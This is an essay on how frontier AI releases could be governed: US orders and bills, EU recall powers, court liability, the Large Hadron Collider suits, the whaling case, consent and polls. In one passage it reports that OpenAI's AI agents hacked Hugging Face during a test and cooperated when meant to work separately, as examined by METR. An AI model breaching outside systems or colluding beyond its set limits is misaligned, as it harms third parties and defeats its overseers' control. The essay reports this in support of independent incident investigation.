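President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, created a review but no power to refuse permission for a release. King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* explains that companies can choose whether to give the government their most capable models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before a planned release. The order doesn't extend the testing to biological weapons or loss of control. The White House finished the testing framework in early August, according to Piracy Monitor's *US framework finalized, for testing AI platforms' ability to run cyber attacks*.

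The review soon became less voluntary in practice. Axios reported that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners, then released it to the public in July after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department. OpenAI had in effect waited for permission that no law required it to get. The office of Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, complained in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) that the administration's oversight was unpredictable and its standards for judging a model's risk were opaque.

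The Secure A.I. Development Act, which Senator Warner introduced in July, defines a frontier model by what it can do, including after modification, and sets no compute threshold (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) the model's weights at least 21 days before putting it on the market, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. Unlike the executive order's "up to 30 days", the 21 days are a minimum. A company that didn't comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. But King & Spalding's lawyers point out that the NSA could only offer guidance on what it found, and the company could release the model without fixing anything.

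On September 29 Warner asked the Senate to pass another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which would make reviews of frontier models mandatory. He asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). The Senate never voted, so the defeat doesn't show how many senators opposed the bill. Earlier that month the AI Emergency Button Act, a "kill switch" bill from the Republican John Kennedy, had failed under the same procedure (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026).

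A third attempt, a draft from Senate negotiators, would have let the government block unsafe models, given AI companies a duty of care and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The talks had stalled by the day of Cruz's objection (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). AI executives signed the voluntary White House Accord that same day.

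Representative Jay Obernolte's *The FRONTIER Act*, a House bill from July, would set up federal oversight of frontier AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the bill would still let developers decide whether to release models that pose a serious threat. The group also objects that it would override state laws immediately, while the private market of safety reviewers it relies on would take years to build. Unlike the company heads' plans, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a House discussion draft from June, defines acceptable risk mitigation partly by a model's anticipated benefits, so officials applying it would have to consider why a release was worth its risks.

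Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the toughest of these American proposals, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025, before the disputes of 2026. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a mandatory programme for testing the most powerful systems for dangerous behaviour. The department runs the laboratories that look after American nuclear weapons, so it has staff who are used to secret and dangerous work. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* puts the fine for not complying at a minimum of $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. Warner's minimum comes to $36.5 million a year, which a company expecting billions from a new model might choose to pay. Hawley's bill has been with a Senate committee since he introduced it.

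### Europe's power to recall a model

The European Union has gone further than the United States. Its AI Act makes providers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to things such as public health and safety. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can show they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused.

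A signatory must describe in advance how it will decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable, and justify that method. It may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. It then sends the European Commission's AI Office a report with a detailed justification for that finding, the safety margins it used, the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and an account of how it decided. A framework on METR's website (2025) shows how a developer can do this. The developer defines tiers of risk by what a model can do and decides whether each risk is acceptable. If one isn't, it adds safeguards and reassesses the risk.

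Companies following the code must therefore give reasons, whereas the state laws mainly require disclosure. But the company still writes the criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Office can ask whether the company applied them properly and whether its justification is good enough under the Act, but the Act does not give the office its own figure for how much risk Europeans should bear.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. The Commission can then require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can review the fines. The Commission appears not to have restricted or recalled any frontier model so far. Four months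 is too short to tell whether the threat of these measures is changing what companies do.

A provider doesn't need the Commission's approval to launch a model, so the Commission can refuse a model only after launch, which is too late if people have already downloaded it.

### Political misuse and capture

Americans who distrust a power to refuse permission can point to the June order, which Commerce issued without a published test or a hearing. A president with permanent power to block models could use it against companies that displeased him. The people who would run the process are also exposed to politics. Kahn reports that the administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months.

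Supporters reply that officials were improvising with powers that Congress had designed for other purposes. A statute can't guarantee an honest agency, but it could require the same test for every developer and let judges enforce that requirement. Anthropic's framework would forbid the agency from favouring or punishing a company for reasons unrelated to its models' risks, and would let the company challenge a remedy quickly in court. Had these rules been in force in June, Commerce would have had to explain to a judge why it had singled out Fable 5.

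Moving the power further from the White House, as Hassabis proposes, makes it easier for the industry to capture. FINRA's critics say the brokerage industry has captured it. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement there, who thinks FINRA's fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it applied the label to none. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities disputes, found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG's clients may have an interest in making FINRA look lax, but zero is still surprisingly low.

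Capture can also work by keeping competitors out. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) notes the criticism that the rules OpenAI and Anthropic support could make it harder for smaller companies to keep up. The large developers already have the lawyers and government contacts needed for certification. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds avoid much of this problem by exempting small firms, but they also exempt a small firm with a dangerous model. Hassabis's benchmarks would cover that firm's model but wouldn't exempt small firms. A regulator could cover every dangerous model and use fees from large companies to pay for small firms' tests, which would cost the large companies very little.

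Anthropic also proposes that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, especially when the stakes are high. This is a good way to prevent companies from choosing lenient evaluators. Pooled funding would keep evaluators from depending on the companies they review. The October draft reportedly lets a developer pay its evaluator, which offers less protection.

### Licensing and free speech

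In the United States, requiring a licence to release a model may conflict with the First Amendment. Courts there are very suspicious of "prior restraint", in which the government forbids expression before it takes place. In 1999 a federal appeals panel in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* ruled that the government couldn't make a mathematician get an export licence before publishing encryption source code. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it sets no precedent, but a developer who wanted to publish model weights would make much the same argument as the mathematician.

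The best reply is that a frontier model performs actions as well as expressing ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech, but upheld a ban on posting it because of what the program did. A rule against releasing a model that can break into power grids is also about what the model does. The reply is weaker for a rule about what a model may tell people, such as the steps for making a pathogen. The courts have not settled how much of a model or its output counts as speech.

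Legislators can reduce the danger through the design of the procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a system for licensing films and explained what such a system would need to be constitutional. The censor has to go to court and carry the burden of proof, any restraint before a ruling must be brief, and the court has to decide promptly. Anthropic's option of making the agency sue, with temporary orders that lapse unless a court upholds them, fits these conditions well, unlike a system in which no model may be released until its developer proves it safe. If courts treated models mainly as speech, American law would push towards the weaker kind of refusal.

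### Expertise and rivals abroad

Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, and Anthropic admits in its framework that a mature field of independent evaluators doesn't yet exist. People who don't understand the model could block a useful release for no reason, and their approval would falsely reassure the public.

Industry fees would help by paying technical salaries that a government department can't, and secret tests would stop companies from preparing for them. Finding enough time is harder. METR's November study of research speed at Anthropic took eleven weeks and still left a wide range of uncertainty, even with far better access than most regulators would have. A 30-day review can show whether a model does well on known cyberattack tasks, but it's unlikely to settle whether the model is speeding up the development of its successor. A body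 with the power to refuse would need to follow each company's work continuously, so that the 30-day review was a final check on things it mostly knew already.

The other practical objection is that a refusal binds only the companies within a government's reach. If Washington delayed an American model for three months while a Chinese developer released a similar one, Americans would bear much of the same risk without the benefits. To address this, Hassabis proposes applying the tests to every frontier model that anyone wants to deploy in the United States. The American market is big enough that foreign companies might submit to them. Kahn notes that many countries' drug regulators already rely on American decisions, but he also points out that a government building a model for its own military doesn't need access to American customers. A market rule also can't do much about weights that people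 have already downloaded. Hassabis warned in July that dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities could be in open models, beyond any government's control, within 18 months.

Altman's forum and Belfield's chip rules are meant to reach these cases by withholding something other countries need, and some campaigners want a treaty banning superintelligence altogether. Withholding chips works only while the excluded country can't make or smuggle in enough chips. The objection about rivals is strongest when an equally dangerous foreign model is about to appear. It is much weaker when the model under review is well ahead of every foreign one, because a refusal then delays a new danger by at least some months. The administration made such a claim about Mythos in June. A permanent body would have to check this claim each time, and it would need to know foreign models about as well as American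 ones.

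## The case for judging afterwards, in courts and inquiries

Some people would leave it to the courts to decide whether a release was justified, because a judge who hears a lawsuit a year later can look at what people did with the model, while an official who reviews it before release has to predict what they will do. Courts already decide whether railways, drug companies and mine owners took reasonable care. If a release injures someone, the victim sues, both sides present evidence, and a judge or jury decides whether the company should have acted differently. Nobody has to create a regulator or delay the many models that turn out to be harmless.

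A court also has powers that METR doesn't. In American civil cases, each side can demand the other's internal documents and question its employees under oath. If OpenAI's three dismissed researchers sued the company, a judge could order it to produce the messages at the centre of the dispute. The company doesn't choose the judge and can't end the case by withdrawing an invitation.

### Negligence and the Hand formula

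Most claims of this kind would be for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care and injuring someone as a result. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a company was at fault for leaving a moored barge unattended. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

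B < P × L

Suppose a company could delay a model's release for two weeks so that hospitals could patch the flaws the model finds most easily. The delay would cost $10 million and cut the chance of an attack that does $1 billion of damage from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. It would prevent an expected loss of 1.5 percent of $1 billion, or $15 million, which is more than it costs, so a company that skipped it would be negligent. If the delay cost $20 million, the company could release the model at once without being negligent.

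Judges rarely have figures this tidy, and juries mostly rely on a general sense of what a careful company would do. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require anyone to make this comparison. A company can't win just by showing that it did what its rivals do. In an earlier case, about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm, Hand held the owner at fault for not supplying radios that would have picked up the weather forecast, even though few tug owners did. He wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new precaution.

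A negligence case needs an injury, however. Eric Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, an article about lawsuits against a particle collider, points out that someone can drive carelessly all day without invading anyone's legal rights, as long as nobody gets hurt. Similarly, a company that releases a model recklessly but injures no one may never have to defend the decision in court. When there is an injury, the jury knows the outcome, and a risk that looked remote beforehand can seem obvious. The victim also has to prove that the injury would not have happened without the company's carelessness, which is difficult if an attacker who used its model could have used a rival's instead.

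### Losses too large to pay

A company has a financial reason to follow the formula only for damages it could pay. Suppose a precaution costs $500 million and removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of a pandemic that would do $2 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $2 billion, so the formula calls for the precaution. But if the company and its insurers could pay at most $50 billion, their expected liability is only $50 million, a tenth of what the precaution costs.

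When the possible loss is everyone on Earth, the formula hardly gives a usable answer. Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, estimated the costs and benefits of an American particle collider, and Johnson shows the problem by slightly changing two of Posner's guesses.

| | Posner's figures | Johnson's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Research benefit over ten years | $2.1 billion | $3.0 billion |
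| Cost of building and running the collider | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Chance of human extinction over ten years | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Value of the loss | $500 trillion | $180 trillion |
| Expected loss | $500 million | $180 million |
| Net result | Loss of $100 million | Gain of $1.1 billion |

Posner valued a life at $50,000, far below the $5 million that economists had inferred from wages in dangerous jobs, because he thought people would accept very small risks for disproportionately little money. Johnson used $35,000 and guessed that the benefits were larger. Neither had much evidence for his inputs, and Posner admitted plucking one "out of the air". Treating extinction as an infinite loss is no better, because any risk above zero, even one in a trillion, then has an infinite expected loss.

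### The suits against the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border where CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, collides subatomic particles. Some people feared that it would destroy the Earth. A lawsuit would be impossible after that, so they asked courts to stop it beforehand.

Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii in March 2008. The federal district court's ruling, *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), lists the three disasters they feared. The collisions might make a "strangelet", a hypothetical kind of matter that would convert the whole planet into more of itself. They might make a tiny black hole that the Earth would fall into. Or they might make a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole, and start a runaway reaction.

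CERN had its own theorists review these possibilities. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) found no risk from any of them. Much of their argument relies on cosmic rays, particles from space that have been hitting the Earth and other bodies at enormous energies for billions of years. According to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, cosmic rays have already produced as many collisions on Earth as about a million LHC experiments would. Across the universe, the equivalent of more than ten trillion such experiments takes place every second, yet stars still exist. A black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth, whereas one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. CERN's physicists therefore also considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap a fast black hole. These stars couldn't exist if such black holes could destroy them.

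This is a strong argument, but no American court ruled on whether it was right. Sancho and Wagner relied on an environmental law that requires federal agencies to study the effects of major federal actions. The United States had contributed $531 million to the collider, less than a tenth of its cost, and had no vote in CERN's council. Judge Helen Gillmor held that she therefore had no jurisdiction. She wrote that the debate "is of concern to more than just the physicists", but suggested, according to Johnson, that it should be settled through the political process. Even if the plaintiffs had won, the law would only have required a pause while officials wrote a report.

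Wagner appealed and lost in 2010. Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) reproduces the short ruling, in which three judges held that he had no standing, meaning no right to bring the case. He needed to show a credible threat of injury and had shown only a "speculative fear of future harm". The judges added that the US government didn't control the collider, and that CERN, which did, was not a party to the case. A Swiss court dismissed another suit because a treaty gives CERN immunity there. The European Court of Human Rights sent a brief e-mail declining to intervene and gave no reasons.

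### Germany's higher standard

A German woman living in Zurich went to court to make Germany use its membership of CERN to keep the Large Hadron Collider at energies that older machines had already reached. She argued that the planet might otherwise have less than five years left. In February 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG, 2010) refused to take her case, but it set out what the state owes citizens who face such a risk.

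Under the court's strict standard, the worse the possible harm, the less likely it has to be before the state must act. A scientific project may go ahead only if current science practically excludes an apocalyptic outcome. The state must gather the best information it can and have experts assess the risk. If a catastrophe is plausible and scientists discuss it or can't fully exclude it, the state must take precautions or, if it is involved in the project, stop taking part.

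The complainant failed because the court found that she hadn't offered "a coherent account of how her fears would come about" (*German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world*, 2010), which she had to do before any of this applied. The court held that she couldn't just demand that the government disprove a warning. She had to deal with the arguments against it, and she couldn't rely on ideas that contradicted established physics or that nobody could check independently. The judges thought a looser rule would let anyone stop any research project by inventing a suitable disaster.

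The judges also refused to settle the physics. In their view, the government should weigh rival scientific opinions, and a court only checks whether it did so responsibly. An administrative court in Münster later rejected the woman's claims too. It relied on CERN's safety reports, according to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*.

An AI company would find it harder to end a case this way. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so a claimant wouldn't need an environmental law to sue it in an American court. It has also placed GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, so a claimant could quote the company itself to show that the danger exists. The German judges distinguished the collider from two earlier cases about nuclear power because everyone in those cases agreed that radioactivity could kill, and the dispute was about whether engineers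 could contain it. A suit over Astra's safeguards would be more like the nuclear cases. But German judges would then defer to any careful assessment by their government, and American judges would still want a claimant whom the release threatened in particular.

### Judging the scientists

Johnson thinks judges gave up too easily. Courts do occasionally forbid carelessness before it hurts anyone. In 1946 a railway in Kentucky asked a federal appeals court to stop a coal company from removing the pillars that held up its mine, because the mountain might slide onto the track. Equal numbers of experts testified on each side. The appeals court agreed that a disaster was unlikely, but it wrote that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds" and sided with the railway.

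Nobody could apply that sentence literally, since almost every activity puts somebody's life at some risk. Johnson also admits that a judge can't check the equations of particle physics and that expert witnesses don't solve the problem. Physicists who defend the collider may fear for their careers, and those who oppose it may fear for their lives. He suggests that judges examine the people and institutions behind a safety claim instead, with four questions:

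1. Could the underlying theory be wrong? A new or fast-changing theory deserves less confidence than an old one.
2. Could the scientists have made an ordinary mistake, such as a miscalculation or a bad assumption?
3. Could honest people have overlooked the danger because of groupthink or a habit of dismissing outsiders?
4. Could ambition or self-interest have influenced the assessment?

A judge could stop a project on the basis of one or more of these. Courts are good at such questions because they can make people testify about doubts they kept to themselves and have long experience of deciding whom to trust.

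CERN did poorly on Johnson's preliminary review. In 1999 physicists gave an assurance that no foreseeable accelerator could make a black hole, but within two years new theories suggested that the LHC might. CERN then relied on the prediction that any such black hole would evaporate, until a leading theorist questioned it. Johnson finds that everyone who wrote the two main papers on black holes had ties to CERN, and he compares this to a drug company selling a medicine because five of its employees think it's safe. He also notes that four physicists who had assessed an earlier collider called a 1-in-5,000 risk of destroying the Earth "comfortable".

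Johnson left the final decision to a judge with more evidence than he had. The LHC has since run for years without destroying the Earth, as CERN's reviewers expected. A judge who had stopped it because of the reviewers' conflicts of interest would have delayed the discovery of the Higgs boson without preventing a disaster. The four questions can show that an assurance is untrustworthy, but it may still be correct, so they would work better as grounds for ordering a new review than for a permanent ban. The physicist Francesco Calogero had suggested using two teams for such a review, one assessing the danger as objectively as possible and the other trying to prove that the experiment is dangerous.

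The questions are easier to answer for AI than they were for CERN. The science of how large models behave is very young, and the people who sign the safety reports often own shares in the company. A judge can understand that conflict of interest without technical training.

### Japan's whales

The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between countries, heard a case in which Japan justified its whaling as research. The 1946 whaling convention lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". After the International Whaling Commission banned commercial whaling, Japan kept hunting in the Antarctic under such permits. Australia sued on May 31, 2010, arguing that the research was a cover for commercial whaling.

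In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the court asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable for achieving its stated objectives, and it expected Japan to explain the basis for its choices. It did not try to define science or find out what Japanese officials really wanted. According to the Australian Antarctic Division's *The laws of whaling*, this approach moved attention away from the technical question of whether the programme was scientific research. The judges accepted that the work was broadly scientific and that killing some whales could be a reasonable way to do it. They also held that selling the meat to fund research did not by itself make the permits unlawful.

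Japan lost because of the details of its programme. It planned to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks each season. The minke target was roughly double that of its previous programme, although the research was much the same. The judges found little evidence that Japan had examined whether it could kill fewer whales by using other methods, such as taking small tissue samples from living animals. Japan also had no convincing explanation for using different time periods to calculate the sample sizes for different species.

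The actual catch was the most damaging evidence. Japan killed 853 minke whales in the first season but only 103 in 2012–13. Over the first seven seasons it took 18 fin whales and no humpbacks. Japan blamed much of the shortfall on protesters who obstructed its ships, but it had kept the original targets and maintained that the smaller catches still produced useful results. If 103 minke whales were enough, it was hard to see why the programme needed 850. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers from the programme, neither about its stated objectives.

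The court ruled against Japan by 12 votes to 4 (Marine Technology News). It ordered Japan to revoke its existing permits and issue no more for this programme (Koh 2014, *ICJ Rules in Case Concerning Whaling in the Antarctic*).

### Research as a reason to build a model

AI developers sometimes argue that they need powerful models to learn how to make such models safe. A court could test this claim in much the same way. Suppose a company spends $2 billion training a model and says it needs one this capable to study how AI systems deceive people. The judges could ask why the study needed a model of that size, whether the researchers had tried the previous model first, and what they had found out, without deciding whether the study was good science. If the company had given the study 1 percent of the model's computing time, then cut the study in half without changing the training plan, the judges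 could conclude that the plan wasn't reasonable for its stated purpose, even without proof that anyone had lied.

But the company chooses the purpose it states. If it says it wants to stay at the frontier to influence its rivals, almost any powerful model is a reasonable means to that end. The method also doesn't weigh research against risk, and a well-designed experiment can still be too dangerous to run. Australia could use this method only because the convention made research a legal condition for the permits. No American law makes the release of a model depend on its value for research.

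The whaling judgment was slow, too. It took three years and ten months, and Japan kept hunting in the meantime. In 2015 Japan returned to the Antarctic with a new research programme and a target of 333 minke whales. It left the whaling commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. An AI company that lost in court could likewise redesign its research plan, and by then it would probably have replaced the disputed model several times.

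### Necessity as a defence

Activists from Stop AI, a protest group, broke the law hoping to use a necessity defence to put the risks of OpenAI's work before a jury. A defendant who argues necessity admits the act but says it was the only way to prevent something worse. In California, the defendant must show, among other things, that there was an emergency and no adequate legal alternative.

Wynd Kaufmyn helped block the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco offices. According to the Israeli news site ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), the jury didn't accept that fear of AI justified breaking the law. She received a 14-day sentence, and IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) describes her as the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest.

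We can learn little from the verdict about whether OpenAI's work is justified. A juror could believe that the company is endangering everyone and still convict, because locking a door for a morning doesn't make anyone safer or because Kaufmyn could have lobbied legislators instead. An acquittal would have been just as unclear, since juries don't give reasons. The trial was also about her conduct, so OpenAI had no duty to defend its own. A civil suit against the company would be a much better way to raise the question.

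### METR's six days at OpenAI

An inquiry can examine a decision even if no victim sues and the decision did little damage. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR proposed that companies keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported. OpenAI then let METR investigate this incident.

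The resulting report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on August 26. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI invited them back twice, partly to give them fuller records after they pointed out gaps in the first set. They read the models' reasoning as well as their actions, and reconstructed how many AI agents had cooperated when they were supposed to work separately. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

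OpenAI limited the investigation to events between June 26 and July 13. METR could not examine earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except the basic terms of the arrangement. METR stated that, except where the report noted it, nothing OpenAI removed was important to METR's conclusions. OpenAI published its own account on the same day, which METR had not seen beforehand and did not check. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) described matters that the company had still not disclosed.

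METR needs companies to invite it in, and a harsh report might persuade them not to invite anyone after the next incident. METR wrote that this concern had affected some of its choices in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, though it stood by its main findings. A judge or an official investigator with the power to demand documents wouldn't have this concern.

The limits also prevented METR from addressing whether the test was justified. METR could explain what the models did and how they reasoned about it. To decide whether OpenAI should have run the test as it did, an investigator would have to ask who approved it, what they knew from the earlier incidents, and what better isolation would have cost. Applying Hand's formula requires the same facts. Hugging Face could try to obtain them by suing OpenAI, but most civil cases settle, often confidentially. American courts are also reluctant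 to award damages for negligence that caused only financial loss. A public inquiry with legal powers would avoid both difficulties, if legislators created one.

### When nobody is left to sue

The central objection to judging afterwards is that some harms leave no one to bring the case. If a model helped someone cause human extinction, no claimants, defendants or court would remain. Even in ordinary cases, Johnson explains, American law awards no damages for death itself. Relatives can claim for their own losses, and the estate can claim for the victim's suffering before death, but someone who carelessly and instantly kills a person with no family will generally owe nothing.

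Defenders of judging afterwards reply that liability mainly influences how companies behave before anyone is hurt. A company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to test its model and delay a doubtful release, even if no case reaches a court. Its insurers have a reason to inspect its safeguards and charge more if they are poor.

This reply is convincing for something like the attack on hospitals, because a company that expects to pay the full $1 billion will accept a delay that costs $10 million. It fails for the $2 trillion pandemic, because the company expects to go bankrupt long before it has paid for the damage. Compulsory insurance would help a little. Operators of American nuclear plants have to carry private insurance and contribute to a common fund after a serious accident. But Congress also capped their liability, and no insurer covers a catastrophe that would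 end civilization.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a better remedy. When a small accident shows that a company was taking a much larger risk, a court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger harm, which the company could never pay for if it happened. Suppose the same kind of carelessness causes a hundred small accidents for every $2 trillion pandemic. If each small accident cost the company an extra $20 billion, the company would have roughly the right incentive in advance. A jury would first need a believable estimate of how often small accidents come before large ones, and Posner's and Johnson's figures for the collider show how easily such guesses change the answer. The Supreme Court has also held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for the actual harm. After an accident that did $10 million of damage, a court could therefore usually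 add no more than about $90 million.

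## The case for asking those who bear the risk

Court-awarded damages compensate people for a risk they never agreed to take. Some critics of the AI companies think this lack of consent is the main thing wrong with a release. They argue that a company is not entitled to risk other people's lives even if it has correctly concluded that a model will do more good than harm and every expert agrees. Similarly, a surgeon needs a patient's consent even for an operation the surgeon knows would help.

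A surgeon only has to ask one patient, though, whereas a frontier model may expose almost everyone to a small risk. People who hold this view have to explain what asking would involve and what happens if somebody says no.

### The right not to be put at risk

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The managers can either send in the only repairman who knows how to fix it, who has a 90 percent chance of dying in an explosion just after he finishes, or let the gas out, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. The first choice causes 0.9 expected deaths and the second causes 10, so anyone who only adds up deaths sends in the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse to send him in, because doing so would be unfair to him. More generally, Hansson objects to sums in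 which one person's benefit cancels another person's danger.

Contractualists, the best known being the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, make this concern central to right and wrong. They ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a rule that permits the act, and they compare people's objections one at a time without adding them up. The repairman has a stronger objection than any single neighbour.

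The same test can be surprisingly lenient on an AI company. Suppose a release gives each of 8 billion people an extra one-in-a-million chance of being killed and a two-in-a-million chance of being saved by a new medicine. Nobody has much reason to object beforehand, although about 8,000 people will die. Contractualists disagree about whether to consider the weak objection everyone has before the release or the strong one the victims have after it.

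Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by others. Without exceptions, this right would be absurd in any society that uses technology, as Steigleder also argues in *Risk and Rights*. You could stop strangers from driving through your town, and they could stop you from heating your house with coal. Hansson calls the result a "society of stalemates". Ignoring risks below some fixed probability doesn't help much, because a theory of rights gives no reason to choose one limit over another.

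Hansson looks for an exception that would allow driving without allowing everything. Drivers endanger each other, but each of them also gets to drive. People can also exchange different risks, as when they live near a factory whose products they never buy but use goods from a factory far away. Hansson concludes that a risk must be "part of an equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to the advantage of the person exposed. He adds "equitable" to rule out a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off for it.

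A farmer in Bolivia who has never used GPT-6 Astra still bears some of the risk from frontier AI. To satisfy Hansson's rule, OpenAI would have to show that frontier AI gives her something, perhaps cheaper medicines, that outweighs her share of that risk. It would also have to show that her part is fair compared with what subscribers and shareholders get. A figure for the total benefit wouldn't show either. But the rule doesn't require anyone to ask her. Someone else decides whether the system is fair to her, and Hansson, who calls the rule preliminary, doesn't say who.

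### Who would certify the answer

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, organised an open letter in March 2023. The letter asked AI labs to pause training for at least six months on any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports over 33,700 signatures. The signatories didn't think unelected company leaders should make such decisions for everyone. The labs were supposed to use the pause to write shared safety rules, and outside experts would check that the labs followed them. No leading lab paused, and even if one had, it could have resumed training after six months without anyone certifying that the public agreed.

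The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published on October 22, 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that would greatly outperform people at almost all mental work. According to Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the signatories want the ban to last, not for a fixed period, but until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build such AI safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time of Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

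Neither condition has a threshold or anyone appointed to judge whether it has been met. Suppose 70 percent of AI researchers said in a survey that superintelligence would be safe, and 15 percent expected a catastrophe. A company might call that a consensus, but few people would board an aeroplane if 15 percent of engineers expected it to crash. Many of the researchers would also work for companies that wanted the ban lifted, so someone would have to decide whose answers counted. Someone would also have to decide whether to measure public buy-in by a poll, a vote in Congress or a referendum, and which countries would take part. A one-sentence statement can't settle all this, and it probably attracted so many different signatories because it left these questions open. The ban would stay in force until they were settled, so the vagueness favours those who want it.

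A treaty could specify who decides whether a training run is justified. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and monitor large clusters of chips. Under a treaty like this, the member governments would decide when to relax the ban. But a government's signature is weak evidence that its citizens agree, especially if they didn't elect it.

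Citizens' assemblies come closer to asking people directly. Organisers choose a group of ordinary citizens that resembles the population, let them question experts on each side, and then have them vote. In Ireland, 99 citizens spent five weekends on the country's abortion law, and voters changed the constitution in a referendum in 2018. An assembly could consider a particular model, and its vote would give a definite result. The organisers would still choose the experts and the question. And 99 people can't consent on behalf of everyone else, though they can give some idea of what others would think after hearing the same evidence.

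### Polls

No government has held an assembly or a referendum on a frontier model's release, so opinion polls are the best evidence of what the public wants. The Future of Life Institute published *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) three days before its statement. The institute was campaigning for the result it reported, so two polls from September 2026 are more useful. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports the one by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Quinnipiac University Poll published the other as *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

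| Poll | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, September 29 to October 5, 2025 | When should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% said not until it is proven safe |
| AP-NORC, in Ortutay and Sanders | 2,140 US adults, September 24–28, 2026, margin of error 2.9 points | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slow? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
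| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, published September 30, 2026 | Which of four options is closest to what US AI companies should do? | 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | The same | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |

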